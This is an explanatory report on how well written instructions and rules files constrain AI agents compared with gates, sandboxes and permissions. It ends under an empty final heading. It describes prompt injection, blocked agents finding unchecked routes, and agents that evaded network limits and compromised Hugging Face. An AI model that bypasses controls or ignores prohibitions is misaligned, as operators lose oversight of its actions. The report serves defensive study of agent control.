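# How far instructions and retrieved documents constrain AI agents, compared with enforced technical controls

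## How text and technical controls reach an agent's actions

An AI agent is a language model that software runs in a loop. The model reads text, chooses an action such as running a command or sending an email, reads the result, and repeats. Companies use agents to write code, answer customers and operate computer systems, so a bad choice can delete files or move money. People who deploy agents can try to prevent an action in two broad ways. They can give the model a written rule, which is text telling it not to take the action. Or they can use an enforced control, which sets up the surrounding software so that the action fails whatever the model has read or decided.

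A team that doesn't want its coding agent to publish code with the command `git push` can take three measures. It can write "never push" in the agent's instructions, configure the software to refuse commands that begin with `git push`, and give the agent a credential without permission to change the shared repository. These measures act at different moments and fail in different ways.

### One turn of the loop

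The model itself only produces text. Zhu and Cai (2026), in *From Language Models to World-Acting Systems*, a review of research on agents, split the system into the model, the environment, and the harness, which is the software in between. In their summary the model proposes, the harness mediates and the environment changes. One turn of the loop in OpenAI's coding agent Codex, as the OpenAI engineer Bolin (2026), in *Unrolling the Codex agent loop*, describes it, goes like this:

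1. The harness assembles the context, meaning all the text the model reads before its next output. In Codex that is a system message, the definitions of the available tools, standing instructions, a description of the sandbox, any further instructions from the developer or user, the current folder, and finally the user's request. Each message has a role, and the roles rank in priority from system through developer and user to assistant.
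2. The model produces either a final answer or a tool call, which is a structured request with a tool's name and its arguments (say, the shell tool with `cat README.md`).
3. The harness carries out the tool call.
4. The harness appends the result to the context and queries the model again.

The turn ends when the model responds without a tool call. Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, works in much the same way. Anthropic says a quick question takes two or three passes and a complex job takes dozens of tool calls. A forbidden action happens only if the model proposes it in step 2 and the harness carries it out in step 3.

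### Before the proposal: text

Every written rule enters the context at step 1 or step 4. The system prompt holds the operator's standing instructions and comes before the user's messages. A rules file is a text file in a code repository, such as AGENTS.md or CLAUDE.md, that coding agents load as instructions. A runbook is a step-by-step procedure for an operational task, such as restoring a database. Engineers first wrote runbooks for each other and now give them to agents too. A retrieved document is text that the agent fetches while working, through a search or a tool call. A company's refund policy may well reach the agent this way.

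A system prompt is present from the start, while a policy that the agent has to look up can affect only the calls after the lookup, and has no effect if the agent never looks it up. In long runs, when the context nears the model's limit, the harness replaces older messages with a summary, and Anthropic warns that specific instructions from early in the conversation may not survive. It advises users to put lasting rules in CLAUDE.md, which Claude Code includes in every request.

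Instructions and retrieved documents don't differ in kind once they reach the model. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* (2026), a position paper by researchers from Google, several universities and other companies, points out that a language model processes trusted instructions and untrusted data as a single stream of tokens. Roles mark some text as carrying more weight, but the marking only has an effect if the model respects it. Attackers exploit this through prompt injection, planting text in a web page, email or file in the hope that the agent takes it for an instruction.

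Text can only change what the model is likely to propose. *Runtime Governance for AI Agents* (Kaptein, Khan and Podstavnychy, 2026), a conceptual paper without experiments, describes a prompt as shifting the probability distribution over the paths an agent might take. If the model picks a bad path anyway, the prompt can't stop it. Anthropic likewise tells users in *How Claude remembers your project* that Claude tries to follow CLAUDE.md but that strict compliance isn't guaranteed.

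### After the proposal: enforcement and judgement

Enforced controls act after an agent proposes an action and before the action takes effect. A permission sets which tools, data or operations an agent's identity or credential can reach. A gate checks each tool call against fixed rules before it runs, without using a language model to decide. A sandbox is an isolated environment in which the operating system limits access to files, processes and the network. It acts later than a gate, when a running command tries to open a file or a connection.

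Anthropic notes in its permissions documentation that a Claude Code rule against commands beginning with `git push` doesn't match `git -C . push`, which also pushes. A sandbox with no network access stops both, because it blocks the connection however the command is worded. Security engineers call a component that permits or rejects each request a reference monitor, and they require it to check every request, a principle known as complete mediation.

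A human approver or a guardrail model can check actions at the same point in the loop, but these checks rely on judgement. A guardrail model is a second model that evaluates the agent's inputs, outputs or tool calls and can block them. Claude Code offers both kinds of check. In Manual mode, a person has to approve most file edits, shell commands and network requests. Auto mode, according to Anthropic, gives this job to a classifier model. Either check can stop a call as firmly as a gate does, but both can make mistakes, because a person can misread a prompt and an attacker can craft text to get past a guardrail model.

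The before-and-after division has exceptions. Codex enforces its sandbox and also describes it to the model in text. A Claude Code rule that denies an entire tool removes the tool from the context, before the model can propose using it. A runbook instruction to call a policy-checking service before every refund is still a written rule, because the agent can skip the call; Kaptein and colleagues class this as voluntary compliance. Software that reviews logs after the fact can't prevent anything, but it may be the only option for a customer who uses somebody else's agent and receives only the logs.

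### Attempt rate, execution rate and coverage

A forbidden action has to be both proposed and executed, so researchers can measure attempts and executions separately. The attempt rate is the share of runs in which the agent tries a forbidden action, and the execution rate is the share in which one takes effect. A blocked attempt counts only toward the attempt rate. In the position paper on agent security, it does not count as a violation.

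*When the Agent Edits Its Own Limits* (2026) distinguishes attempts from executions. The study gives eighteen requests to agents that have two configuration tools. It protects six settings, either by a prohibition in the prompt or by a floor, an enforced control that acts when the agent tries to write. An attempt is a protected write in the arguments that reach the tool, and an execution is a protected value that goes through. The study rightly excludes turns that crashed or timed out before any tool call, because they provide no evidence about obedience. The agent could change one setting only by replacing a whole list, which lowered attempts on that setting in every condition, so attempt rates depend partly on how the tools work.

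Published figures often don't distinguish the calls an agent attempts from the calls that run. *NOMOS* (2026), which turns written policies into gates, measured the difference on AgentDojo, a benchmark that exposes agents to prompt injection in simulated workplaces. On the Slack tasks, with a Llama model as the agent and the gate in place, AgentDojo's own flag reported a 10.5% attack success rate, but no malicious calls ran. The flag sometimes counts attempted calls, and sometimes counts attacks that only target what the agent writes.

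*The Causal Impact of Tool Affordance on Safety Alignment in LLM Agents* (2026) tested Llama 3.1 in an environment that blocked forbidden calls and in one that let them through. In one category of 100 scenarios, 82% contained an attempted violation in the blocking environment, and 41% contained a violation that took effect in the permissive one. These figures don't show that a control stopped half of the attempts, because the model behaved differently in the two environments. In the paper's example, one prompt led to a single $2,000 transfer in the blocking environment and to two $1,000 transfers in the permissive one.

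The third quantity is coverage, the share of routes to a forbidden effect that an enforced control checks. The Codex sandbox has partial coverage. Bolin writes that it applies only to the shell tool that Codex provides, and that tools from outside servers have to enforce their own limits.

The three fit together in a short formula. Let *a* be the attempt rate, *c* the coverage, and *b* the chance that the control denies a forbidden call that it checks. An attempt meets a check with probability *c*, and the check then denies it with probability *b*, so the control stops a share *cb* of attempts. What remains is

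execution rate = *a*(1 − *cb*)

Written rules lower *a*. Enforced controls raise *c* and *b*.

Each route should count toward *c* in proportion to how often agents take it, so nine checked routes out of ten give 0.9 only if agents use all ten equally often. The formula also treats every attempt that gets past the control as a success, although some calls fail for ordinary reasons. *b* can be below 1 even for a gate that contains no language model. On AgentDojo's travel tasks, *NOMOS* let through one attack with a Gemma model (0.7% of cases) and two with Llama (1.4%). One attack, a planted calendar event, got through with both models because the compiled rule was weaker than the written clause it was compiled from. The other attack with Llama sent the user's passport and card numbers to an address that the user had named, which the written policy didn't forbid. Raising *b* or *c* would not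 stop that attack, because the formula takes the list of forbidden actions as given.

The formula also helps interpret denial counts. *Formal Policy Enforcement for Agentic Systems* (2026) ran a policy gate on τ²-Bench, a benchmark of simulated customer service. The gate denied at least one call in 68 of 600 airline trials (11%) and 131 of 1,368 retail trials (10%). These shares estimate *acb*, not *a*. If all the denials were correct, the shares are lower bounds on how often the agents tried something forbidden.

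### A worked example

As a hypothetical example, suppose an agent attempts a forbidden action in 2% of tasks and nothing checks its calls. Over 100 independent tasks, the chance of at least one violation is 1 − 0.98^100, or about 87%. Now add a gate that checks 95% of the routes and blocks every forbidden action on them. The violation rate per task drops to 0.02 × 0.05 = 0.1%, and the chance of at least one violation over 100 tasks drops to about 10%.

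| Attempt rate *a* | Coverage *c* | Denial chance *b* | Execution rate per task | At least one violation in 100 tasks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | 0 | n/a | 2% | 87% |
| 1% | 0 | n/a | 1% | 63% |
| 2% | 0.5 | 1 | 1% | 63% |
| 2% | 0.95 | 0.9 | 0.29% | 25% |
| 2% | 0.95 | 1 | 0.1% | 10% |
| 1% | 0.95 | 1 | 0.05% | 5% |

A gate that blocks every violation on half the routes reduces violations no more than instructions that halve the attempts. To match a gate that stops 95% of attempts, text alone would have to cut the attempt rate from 2% of tasks to 0.1%. Even with that gate, a violation rate of 0.1% per task gives a 63% chance of at least one violation over 1,000 tasks.

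### Runs are not independent

The risk over a hundred tasks usually can't be calculated from a single average rate, because the tasks differ in risk or aren't independent. *Revoked but Still Authoritative* (2026) studied agents whose memory systems still supplied revoked text. In 12.9% of trials, the agents took an action that the prompt explicitly prohibited. The rate was 46.1% in one scenario, the deletion of backups, which accounted for 83 of the 116 violations. It averaged 4.6% across the other four scenarios, and one of those, the deletion of logs, had no violations. The 12.9% average is therefore a poor estimate for almost all of the tasks. An agent that faces the backup scenario three times has an 84% chance of at least one violation, if the 46.1% rate holds each time.

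The source of the correlation is fairly clear, at least for classifiers. *Circuits of LLM Classifiers* (2026) gave 20 prompts to eight models, 100 times each. The answers looked independent on any one prompt but were correlated across prompts, because some prompts were harder for all the models. Repeated runs of an agent on one task are probably similar. Each run would be independent but have the same chance of a violation, and since nobody knows that chance in advance, one violation is a reason to expect more.

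The usual measure is the intraclass correlation, the share of total variance that lies between tasks rather than between repeated runs of the same task. Mustahsan, Lim and colleagues (2025), in *Stochasticity in Agentic Evaluations*, found values from 0.304 to 0.774 across models on GAIA, a benchmark of multi-step assistant tasks. *Agents Are Systems, Not Models* (2026) pooled three agent tasks with 2,160 runs each and found that 39.4% of the variance lay between groups of repeated runs. Both studies scored task performance rather than rule-breaking, so they make it likely, but do not show, that violations cluster in the same way.

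The 87% chance of at least one violation in 100 runs assumes that the runs are independent. Suppose instead that the 2% average arises because one set-up in fifty violates the rule every time and the other forty-nine never do. A team that runs one randomly chosen set-up 100 times then has only a 2% chance of any violation, but if there is one, there will be 100. The expected number is two in both cases. For a fixed average, assuming independence therefore overstates the chance of at least one violation and understates how many violations occur when there are any.

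Correlation also limits *b* when the checker is a model. *N* answers from the same guardrail model, with correlation ρ, carry only as much information as *N*/(1 + (*N* − 1)ρ) independent ones. *Quantifying and Correcting Measurement Error in LLM-Generated Classifications* (2025) measured ρ between 0.50 and 0.93 for models judging benchmark answers. At those correlations, ten ratings were worth between 1.07 and 1.81 independent ones, and further ratings added almost nothing.

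### A blocked agent may try another route

The formula also leaves out a link between *a* and *c*, which arises in the loop because a denial goes back into the context as a tool result. According to Anthropic, Claude receives a rejection message and then typically tries a different approach or reports that it couldn't proceed.

When a control blocks an action, it is often best for the agent to try a different approach. In the τ²-Bench trials with at least one denial, the agents still completed the task in 76% of the airline cases and 82% of the retail ones. *AgentLTL* (2026), which checks whether agents follow a prescribed procedure, found that after a block and a warning, agents repeated the call only 0.16% of the time when they had taken a wrong branch and 4.08% of the time when the arguments were wrong. Blocking added calls for most models, about six per run for DeepSeek-V4-Flash and ten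 for Gemma-4-26B-A4B, as the agents tried to fix the blocked calls.

A blocked agent's repaired call can still reach the same forbidden effect by an unchecked route. Kaptein and colleagues warn that constraints can push agents onto paths that no one anticipated, and *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* describes how OpenAI's agents got around network restrictions through a shared package service before they compromised the AI platform Hugging Face. If *r* is the chance that a blocked agent finds and uses an open route, the execution rate becomes *a*(1 − *cb* + *cbr*). With the illustrative 2% attempt rate and 95% gate, *r* = 0.1 raises the rate per task from 0.1% to 0.29%. At *r* = 0.5 the rate is just over 1%, and at *r* = 1 it is the full 2%, because the gate only delays the agent.

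Gaps in technical controls are more serious when there is an attacker, because someone who plants instructions for the agent can direct it to an unguarded route from the start. Controls that cover 95% of routes may then protect no better than none, so security engineers insist on complete mediation, in which every access is checked, rather than a high average.

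## What instructions in the prompt change, and how reliably

A written rule can change only how often an agent attempts a violation. The effect ranges from eliminating one type of violation to more than doubling another. It depends on the model, the wording of the rule and the request, and how many other rules the prompt contains.

### How a rule acts on a tool call

A language model writes a tool call one token at a time, a token being a word or a piece of a word. At each step it computes a probability for every token in its vocabulary, given all the text so far, and the software picks one. The probability of a whole call *x* in a context *C* is the product over its tokens:

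P(*x* | *C*) = P(*x*₁ | *C*) × P(*x*₂ | *C*, *x*₁) × P(*x*₃ | *C*, *x*₁, *x*₂) × …

Adding a rule to the prompt changes *C* and therefore every factor. Developers train models to follow instructions, so the factors for a forbidden call usually shrink. None reaches zero, because the function that turns the model's scores into probabilities gives every token a value above zero. Some sampling settings discard the least likely tokens, but they do so whether or not a rule forbids them.

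Researchers often set the temperature to zero, which makes the software always pick the most probable token. This removes most of the randomness but doesn't make a rule in the prompt binding. Suppose the agent's call is a single choice, and the model gives a forbidden call a 90% probability and a permitted one 10%. If a rule lowers the forbidden call's probability to 60%, the agent still makes that call every time. If the rule lowers it to 40%, the agent stops making the call in that context, but a differently phrased request may raise the probability above 50% again.

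The effect of a rule in the prompt is the difference between how often an agent attempts the forbidden action with the rule and without it, measured over many tasks. The way prompts influence agents does not guarantee that adding a rule will reduce attempts.

### The same policy in two models

*SOCpilot* (Barbieri, Meneses and colleagues, 2026) measured that difference on 200 real incidents from the security operations centre of a financial-sector organisation, and found that it was positive in one model and negative in another. The models read each incident and recommended actions for a human analyst to review, but did not run any tools. They chose from five actions: collecting forensic evidence, isolating a machine, resetting administrator credentials, blocking an outbound address and restoring a machine.

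Each model wrote two plans for every incident at temperature zero, one with the policy text and one without it, for a total of 800. The policy text described each rule in one line, which gave its type, the action it covers, its severity, the repair that software would apply to a violation, and a short reason. Even without the policy text, the prompt marked which actions need approval, so the experiment measures the effect of adding the full rules to those labels.

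| Model | Policy text | Plans with a violation | Restored a machine without approval | Isolated a machine without approval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| claude-sonnet-4-6 | absent | 36.0% | 32.5% | 4.0% |
| claude-sonnet-4-6 | present | 87.0% | 86.5% | 4.5% |
| gpt-5.2 | absent | 54.0% | 52.0% | 4.5% |
| gpt-5.2 | present | 47.0% | 44.5% | 4.5% |

Almost all the change in both models came from one action, restoring a machine. The rise for Claude is far too large to be noise in a sample of 200. The fall for GPT is statistically significant (p = 0.0056), but Barbieri and colleagues consider it too small to matter in practice. When they reran the whole set of incidents three times, total unapproved restorations stayed between 422 and 435.

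It is not known why the policy made one model so much worse. Barbieri and colleagues list the provider's own guardrails, the handling of instructions, refusal style and planning preferences as possible causes, but tested none of them. One conjecture is that a rule about restoring machines draws the model's attention to restoring machines. Another is that Claude treated sending a plan to an analyst as asking for approval, so the rule seemed to permit the recommendation. To test the first conjecture, researchers could replace the policy with text of similar length that mentions restoration without restricting it.

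The second conjecture also affects what counts as a violation here, because the required output was a list of actions, and a model that thought restoration was the right step had no obvious way to add that it should wait for approval. An analyst who read the plan could still have refused it. The 87% is a rate of non-compliant recommendations and doesn't directly measure how often an agent with tools would have restored a machine.

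The researchers then passed every plan through a deterministic verifier, a program that applies the same rules without a language model. It can insert a mandatory step or a missing prerequisite, or remove an action that lacks approval. It changed 56% of the plans and removed 466 unapproved actions (431 restorations and 35 isolations). Violations fell to about zero in both models, with or without the policy text.

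Barbieri and colleagues report that the removals did not lower recall, the share of the human analysts' actions that a plan contains. Removing restorations could not have lowered it, because the researchers reconstructed the human baseline from tasks that analysts had recorded, and it contains no restorations. Removing the 35 isolations probably couldn't either, since the models proposed exactly 35 isolations that the analysts had not carried out. For the same reason, the removals were almost certain to raise precision, the share of a plan's actions that the analysts also took. Precision rose from 67% to 93% for Claude with the policy text. The verifier enforces the rule, but the study can't show whether it also removed restorations that an organisation would have wanted.

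The human baseline contains no violations in 200 cases, but this is also weak evidence that the analysts were careful. No restorations were recorded for them, so none could count as violations. The researchers had no access to approval logs and inferred that isolations were approved from their own mapping of tasks to actions.

Two of the policy's four rules were about approval. No incident or plan triggered the other two, which required containment after a particular kind of attack and evidence collection before restoration. The evidence therefore covers only approval rules, in one wording, at one organisation.

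### Wording

*When the Agent Edits Its Own Limits* varied the wording across eighteen requests, in three groups of six. Direct requests name the setting to change. Indirect requests describe a goal that is most directly achieved by changing a protected setting. For example, an owner who wants to reach the agent from a laptop on the same wifi needs the agent to listen on a wider network address. The remaining six ask for legitimate changes that should succeed.

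The researchers wrote one prohibition that named the six protected fields and another that described the six forbidden effects without naming any field. They also tested the two together. In most conditions, the main model, gpt-5.6-luna, handled each request six times, three times in each of two runs.

| Protection | Indirect requests: protected value saved | Direct requests: protected value saved |
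|---|---|---|
| None | 8 of 36 | 17 of 36 |
| Prompt naming the fields | 10 of 36 | 0 of 36 |
| Prompt naming the effects | 0 of 36 | 19 of 36 |
| Both texts (one run only) | 3 of 18 | 1 of 18 |
| Enforced floor | 0 of 36 (3 attempts) | 0 of 36 (23 attempts) |

Each prohibition stopped the requests that shared its vocabulary and had no measurable effect on the others. Even with the field names in the prompt, a request about a secrets manager led the model, in all six passes, to change the setting that controls how callers authenticate. The two prohibitions together let through 4 of 36 protected changes, compared with 12 of 36 without any prohibition in the same run. The researchers conclude that the model compares the prohibition with the request rather than with the effect of the call. The results fit that explanation, but the experiment didn't test it separately.

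A team that writes a prohibition usually doesn't know how users will phrase their requests. If the team tests only requests that repeat the prohibition's wording, it will overestimate the protection. In this study, the field-naming prompt would have scored 100% on such a test.

The floor is built into the configuration tool, which compares the requested field and value with a fixed list before saving. It rejects any new value for five of the six fields, because it can't always determine whether a change narrows or widens a limit. It rejects a change to the sixth field only if the new value would switch off a safeguard on writes that follow untrusted content.

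The floor barely changed how often gpt-5.6-luna attempted a protected change. It did so on 26 of 72 requests with the floor and 25 of 72 without protection, but with the floor it saved none. Across all the floor conditions, including those with a small Llama model, the agents attempted protected changes in 65 of 167 cases and saved none. The researchers also wrote seventeen requests to find gaps, some paraphrasing a change and others pressing the agent after a refusal. On these, gpt-5.6-luna saved a protected value in 31 of 51 cases without protection. With the floor, it attempted to save one in 33 of 98 cases and never succeeded. The guarantee covers only changes made through this tool, so an agent with shell access can still edit the configuration file directly.

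The prompt results are less certain than the floor's zero, which follows from the code. Repeated passes of one request tend to agree, so each group of 36 carries about as much information as six independent cases. On the small Llama model, the field-naming prompt had no visible benefit (8 of 11 cases against 7 of 12). A defect in the harness also placed the user's message after the agent's tool calls, starting with the second model call of each turn. The researchers expect that some counts may change when they repeat the runs.

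Other evidence suggests that a concrete list works better than a general instruction. Lee and Lee (2026), in *Subjects, Not Authors*, cite an experiment with a proxy between agents and their tools. The rate of unauthorised calls was 48.5% to 68.5% when only the prompt restricted the agent, and 4.0% to 37.0% when the prompt listed the permitted tools. It was zero when the proxy hid the unauthorised tools from the agent.

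Whether an agent follows a rule depends on the type of rule as well as its phrasing. *Faithful Where It Can Be Checked* (2026) audited an agent that helped people reflect, and found that it followed rules about countable things, such as length, but not rules about manner, such as challenging the user. After the researchers strengthened a caution against excessive validation, the share of turns in which the agent praised the user fell from 84% to 52%. The participants changed at the same time, so the new wording may not account for the whole drop. In *A First Look at Coding Agents' Compliance with AI Contribution Rules* (2026), quoting a disclosure rule raised one agent's compliance to 77%, but no prompt made any agent hand a step to a human.

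### The number of rules

System prompts tend to grow, because each incident gives someone a reason to add a rule. *Prompt Design at Scale* (Eliav, 2026) measured how compliance changes as rules are added. Five models wrote short essays under 10 to 160 rules, such as an exact closing sentence, a set number of paragraphs, or words to include or avoid. A program checked every rule. Each figure below is the share of 160 answers that satisfied every rule.

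| Model | 10 rules | 20 rules | 40 rules | 80 rules |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 93.8% | 75.0% | 23.8% | 0% |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 91.9% | 82.5% | 31.2% | 1.9% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 85.0% | 59.4% | 11.9% | 0% |
| Qwen 35B | 72.5% | 45.0% | 10.0% | 0% |
| Qwen 27B | 58.8% | 35.0% | 9.4% | 0.6% |

Some of this fall is arithmetic. If a model follows each rule with probability *p*, independently of the others, it satisfies all *N* rules with probability *p*^*N*, which shrinks as *N* grows even if *p* stays the same. Claude Sonnet 5's 93.8% at ten rules corresponds to a failure rate of about 0.6% per rule. At that rate, it would have satisfied all 40 rules in 77% of answers. The actual figure of 23.8% implies a failure rate of about 3.5% per rule, so the model followed each rule less reliably as more were added. Harder rules don't explain this, because Eliav added mostly easier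 ones, but the rules may have interfered with each other, since it is hard to fit many required words into an essay of fixed length.

*When Instructions Multiply* (2025) tested prompts with up to ten instructions. As the number grew, the share of answers that satisfied every instruction fell steadily, while accuracy on individual instructions fell less. For someone who cares about one critical prohibition, how often that rule fails matters more than how often an answer satisfies every instruction.

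*Instruction Capacity* (Kutomanov, 2026) reviews several other measurements, including IFScale, a 2025 benchmark by Jaroslawicz and colleagues in which models write a business report that must contain up to 500 given words. When all 500 were required, the best of 20 models included 68% of them. Some reasoning models were nearly flawless up to a threshold and then declined quickly, whereas other models declined steadily from the start. When many words were required, most errors were omissions. With 150 to 200 instructions, models missed those late in the list noticeably more often than those at the beginning.

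Kutomanov tried to express the limit as a single number. He gave GPT-4o mini a list of word replacements to apply to meaningless text, so that the rules were equally simple and didn't depend on each other. The model made 95% of the replacements correctly with up to about 37 or 38 rules, or about half as many when every word needed replacing. GPT-4o mini is an old, small model, so the method is more interesting than the number.

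These tasks are artificial, and rules from real agents seem harder to follow. AgentIF, another benchmark in Kutomanov's review, uses system prompts and user requests from actual agent applications. The best model fully complied with fewer than 30% of them, and models did worst on complicated structures and tool descriptions. In SEQUOR, which tests how well models follow constraints over 50-turn conversations, accuracy on even a single constraint fell by more than 11% between the first turn and the last, and by more than 38% with several constraints.

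The scoring method can hide much of the decline. Kutomanov reports that with ten instructions, a judge model marked 65.7% of the answers in *When Instructions Multiply* as fully compliant, while a program marked 21.3%. A team that uses one language model to check whether another followed its system prompt may therefore overestimate how well it complied.

When a prompt makes many demands, compliance with prohibitions may fall less than compliance with other rules. In Kutomanov's account, Mittal (2026) combined formatting requirements with increasingly difficult tasks. Compliance with requirements for the end of an answer fell by up to 50%, but compliance with prohibitions hardly fell. Repeating the instruction at the end of the prompt often restored compliance to between 90% and 100%. A plausible reason for the difference is that a model can satisfy many prohibitions by doing nothing, whereas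 it has to remember a required step at the right moment. The result may not carry over to agents, because a ban on a tool call may block the easiest way to finish the task, whereas a ban on certain words hardly gets in the way.

Changing the format or position of a long list of rules does not reliably improve compliance. Eliav tested bullets, plain text, prose and tables, and found none that reliably helped across models. Moving 160 rules from the system prompt to the user's message raised Claude Haiku's compliance by 6.6 percentage points and lowered Gemini Flash's by 8.7.

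### How well a prompt can work

Instructions can also be very effective. The prohibition that named the protected fields reduced successful direct requests from 17 to none. In preliminary runs of the same study, gpt-5.6-luna changed no settings until the researchers rewrote the requests to give it permission. It was following a sentence in the tool's description that told it not to configure anything on its own initiative, and no enforced floor backed that instruction.

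Agents in realistic business software also often stay within policy. *CRM-Agent-Bench* (2026) includes 165 tasks with at least one forbidden action, forbidden argument or protected record. Over sixteen runs of the set, agents passed all the relevant checks in 91.2% of 2,640 trials, and most of their failures on those tasks came from leaving required work undone. The figure doesn't show how much the written policy contributed, since on some tasks an agent may have had no reason to do the forbidden thing. The other 232 trials each had a violation, a rate that would be high for an action that deletes data or moves money.

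The largest reported effect comes from OpenAI. After its agents broke into Hugging Face in July 2026 during a cybersecurity evaluation called ExploitGym, OpenAI built a test of how often a model compromises infrastructure during that evaluation. OpenAI's *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* (26 August 2026) states that this propensity "can drop over 100x" with the production ChatGPT harness and system prompt. *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead*, an OpenAI post from the same day, repeats the claim.

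A later passage of the technical report says the drop to less than 1% of the baseline came from Codex's production harness and system prompt, whereas the earlier passage named ChatGPT's. It also describes the experiments as preliminary. OpenAI compared the production set-up with the lighter, generic system prompts that it uses to evaluate research models, so the baseline also included instructions.

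OpenAI changed the prompt and the harness together, so the result doesn't isolate the prompt's effect. The Codex prompt encourages the model to stay within bounds and avoid harmful actions, which could plausibly account for much of the drop, but the new harness could also have made a compromise less likely. Separating their effects would require testing each prompt in each harness, for four conditions in total, and OpenAI describes only two. Lee and Lee correctly report the finding as a result of the harness and prompt together, and point out that such controls only lower the rate of compromise.

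The remaining risk depends on the baseline rate, but in both documents OpenAI gives the ratio without the underlying rates or the number of runs. If, for illustration, the baseline were 50% per run, the production set-up would reduce it to 0.5%. Over ExploitGym's 898 tasks, run once each and independently, the chance of at least one compromise would still be about 99%. With a baseline of 5%, the same hundredfold reduction would lower that chance to about 36%.

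## Rules files in code repositories

A rules file can influence how a coding agent writes code more than the repository's existing code does. There is much less evidence that it stops an agent from taking forbidden actions, and the main study comparing a rules file with an enforced control was inconclusive on this point.

### How agents load the files

Each Claude Code session begins with a fresh context, according to Anthropic, so the harness reloads CLAUDE.md every time. Codex CLI reads AGENTS.md, an open format that any tool can adopt. In *What Open-Source Projects Tell Their Coding Agents*, Zarzycki (2026) dates Claude Code's support for AGENTS.md to 18 September 2026. Claude Code falls back to AGENTS.md when it finds no CLAUDE.md, according to *Claude Code Memory*, a page of notes on a personal website.

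*Stale Instruction Files Override the Code in Coding Agents* (Xu and Wu, 2026) describes where Claude Code and Codex CLI place rules files in the model's context. Claude Code puts CLAUDE.md in a user message directly after the system prompt. In a preamble to the file, Anthropic tells the model that these instructions override any default behaviour and that it must follow them exactly. Codex CLI also uses a user message and wraps AGENTS.md in a tag that marks it as instructions, but adds no such preamble. In both tools, the same message starts with the user's personal file, which applies to all their projects. The project's code enters the context later, as the result of a tool call when the agent opens a file.

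Several project files can apply at once. A line such as `@AGENTS.md` in CLAUDE.md imports another file, and Claude Code reads a subfolder's CLAUDE.md only when it works in that subfolder. A rule in `tests/CLAUDE.md` may therefore be missing from the context until the agent starts on the tests, much like a policy it has to look up.

### What projects write in them

In October 2026, Zarzycki checked 22,854 public GitHub repositories in thirteen programming languages. Each had recent activity and at least 1,000 stars, which users give to projects they like. Of these repositories, 26.3% had an AGENTS.md or CLAUDE.md in the top folder, as did 59.6% of the 89 most-starred. Where a project had both, one file usually just pointed to the other, so Zarzycki treated them as one set of instructions.

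The median set has 818 words, and a tenth of the sets have more than 3,010. On average, 53% of a project's statements are rules, 30% describe the project, and the rest are references such as commands and pointers to other documents. Most sets (77.8%) contain at least one prohibition, but prohibitions make up only 16% of a project's directives on average. The rules are mostly about code conventions, building the software and the agent's workflow. The most common specific subject, checking the work before declaring it done, appears in about half of the repositories.

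Developers give no reason for 74.0% of the directives in these files. In 93 repositories, a framework or other tool inserted its own block of text into the file, so an agent may be following standing instructions that nobody on the project wrote.

Language models sorted the census's 341,852 statements into categories. Zarzycki coded 60 statements by hand to compare. The models matched the hand coding about 82% of the time on whether a statement was a rule or a description, but only 43% to 50% of the time on its broad subject, so the census's figures on subjects are rough.

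### Following the file and finishing the task

Researchers first asked whether rules files help agents finish their work. In *Evaluating AGENTS.md*, Gloaguen, Mündler-Sasahara and colleagues (2026) collected 138 tasks from 12 Python repositories whose developers had written such a file. They tested Claude Code with Sonnet 4.5, Codex with GPT-5.2 and with GPT-5.1 mini, and Qwen Code with a small Qwen model. Each agent did each task without a file, with the developers' file, and with an agent-generated file. The developers' files raised the success rate by 2.4% on average, which could easily be chance (p = 0.21). Generated files lowered it slightly, which could also be chance, and raised the cost of tasks by more than 20%.

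The agents did follow the instructions, though. They used `uv`, a tool for managing Python packages, 1.6 times per task when the file mentioned it and fewer than 0.01 times when it didn't. Projects that mention `uv` probably depend on it, which may explain some of the gap. But the agents also used more project-specific tools with a file than without one. They ran more tests and read more files too, which helps explain the extra cost.

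Khatri (2026), in *Do Context Files Help Coding Agents?*, also found no clear gain in 288 runs on up to 17 tasks from three Python repositories. Khatri removed AGENTS.md from the repository and put its full text in the prompt to ensure that the agent received it. Claude Code passed 53.3% of runs without the text and 55.6% with it, while Codex passed 58.8% without it and 56.9% with it. Khatri estimated that a study this small would detect even a 30-point effect only 57% of the time.

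These pass rates are a poor measure of whether agents obey the file, because the hidden tests check whether a feature works, and an agent can follow every convention in the file and still get the feature wrong. Khatri looked at runs that had narrowly failed and found errors of skill that no sentence in AGENTS.md would have fixed, such as an optimisation that the agent built in full but with a bug.

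A rules file can also change how an agent works without changing whether it succeeds. One project's file included a warning that the full test suite takes more than 20 minutes. Claude Code ran the full suite an average of 2.4 times per run with the warning in its prompt, compared with 3.7 times without it. This is an exploratory result from four tasks, and the difference was not statistically significant.

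### One simple rule over 1,650 sessions

In *Instruction Adherence in Coding Agent Configuration Files*, McMillan (2026) measured obedience directly, using a rule that no agent would follow by accident. Claude Code had to begin every function it wrote or changed with the comment `// @tracked`, supposedly for an internal audit system. McMillan ran 1,650 sessions on five coding tasks, mostly with the model Sonnet 4.6. Without a rules file, none of 524 functions in the main repository had the comment. With a 250-line file that gave the rule near the top, 67.7% of functions did.

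The file clearly caused that change, but the agent still left the comment out of about a third of the functions. The rule is easy to understand, takes almost no effort to follow and doesn't interfere with the task, so most of the usual explanations for noncompliance don't apply.

McMillan then varied the file's length from 25 to 500 lines, the position of the rule, the number of files, and whether a second file contradicted the rule by banning comments inside functions. Average compliance stayed between 60% and 68%, with no statistically detectable differences. The evidence that length and contradiction made no difference is fairly good, but for position and the number of files, the study can rule out only effects larger than about six percentage points.

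McMillan's finding doesn't conflict with Eliav's essay experiment, in which Claude Sonnet 5's failure rate per rule rose by about three percentage points when the number of rules increased from 10 to 40. McMillan's study would probably have missed a change that small, and it scored only one rule, while Eliav scored all of them.

The task affected compliance far more than the layout of the file did. Compliance was 84.4% when the agent built a button and 45.1% when it reworked an existing sidebar. The odds of compliance also fell by about 5.6% on average with each additional function in a session. At that rate, an agent that complies 80% of the time on one function would comply about 63% of the time fifteen functions later.

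McMillan noticed the decline while analysing the data, so it needs an independent test. The decline is also an average, and results varied widely by task and file type. On a login feature, compliance showed no overall downward trend. On an analytics dashboard, compliance in files for reusable interface components fell from 98% in the first three functions to 14% from the sixteenth onwards, while page and layout files stayed high. A developer who checks only the first few functions of a session could therefore greatly overestimate compliance.

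### When the file is out of date

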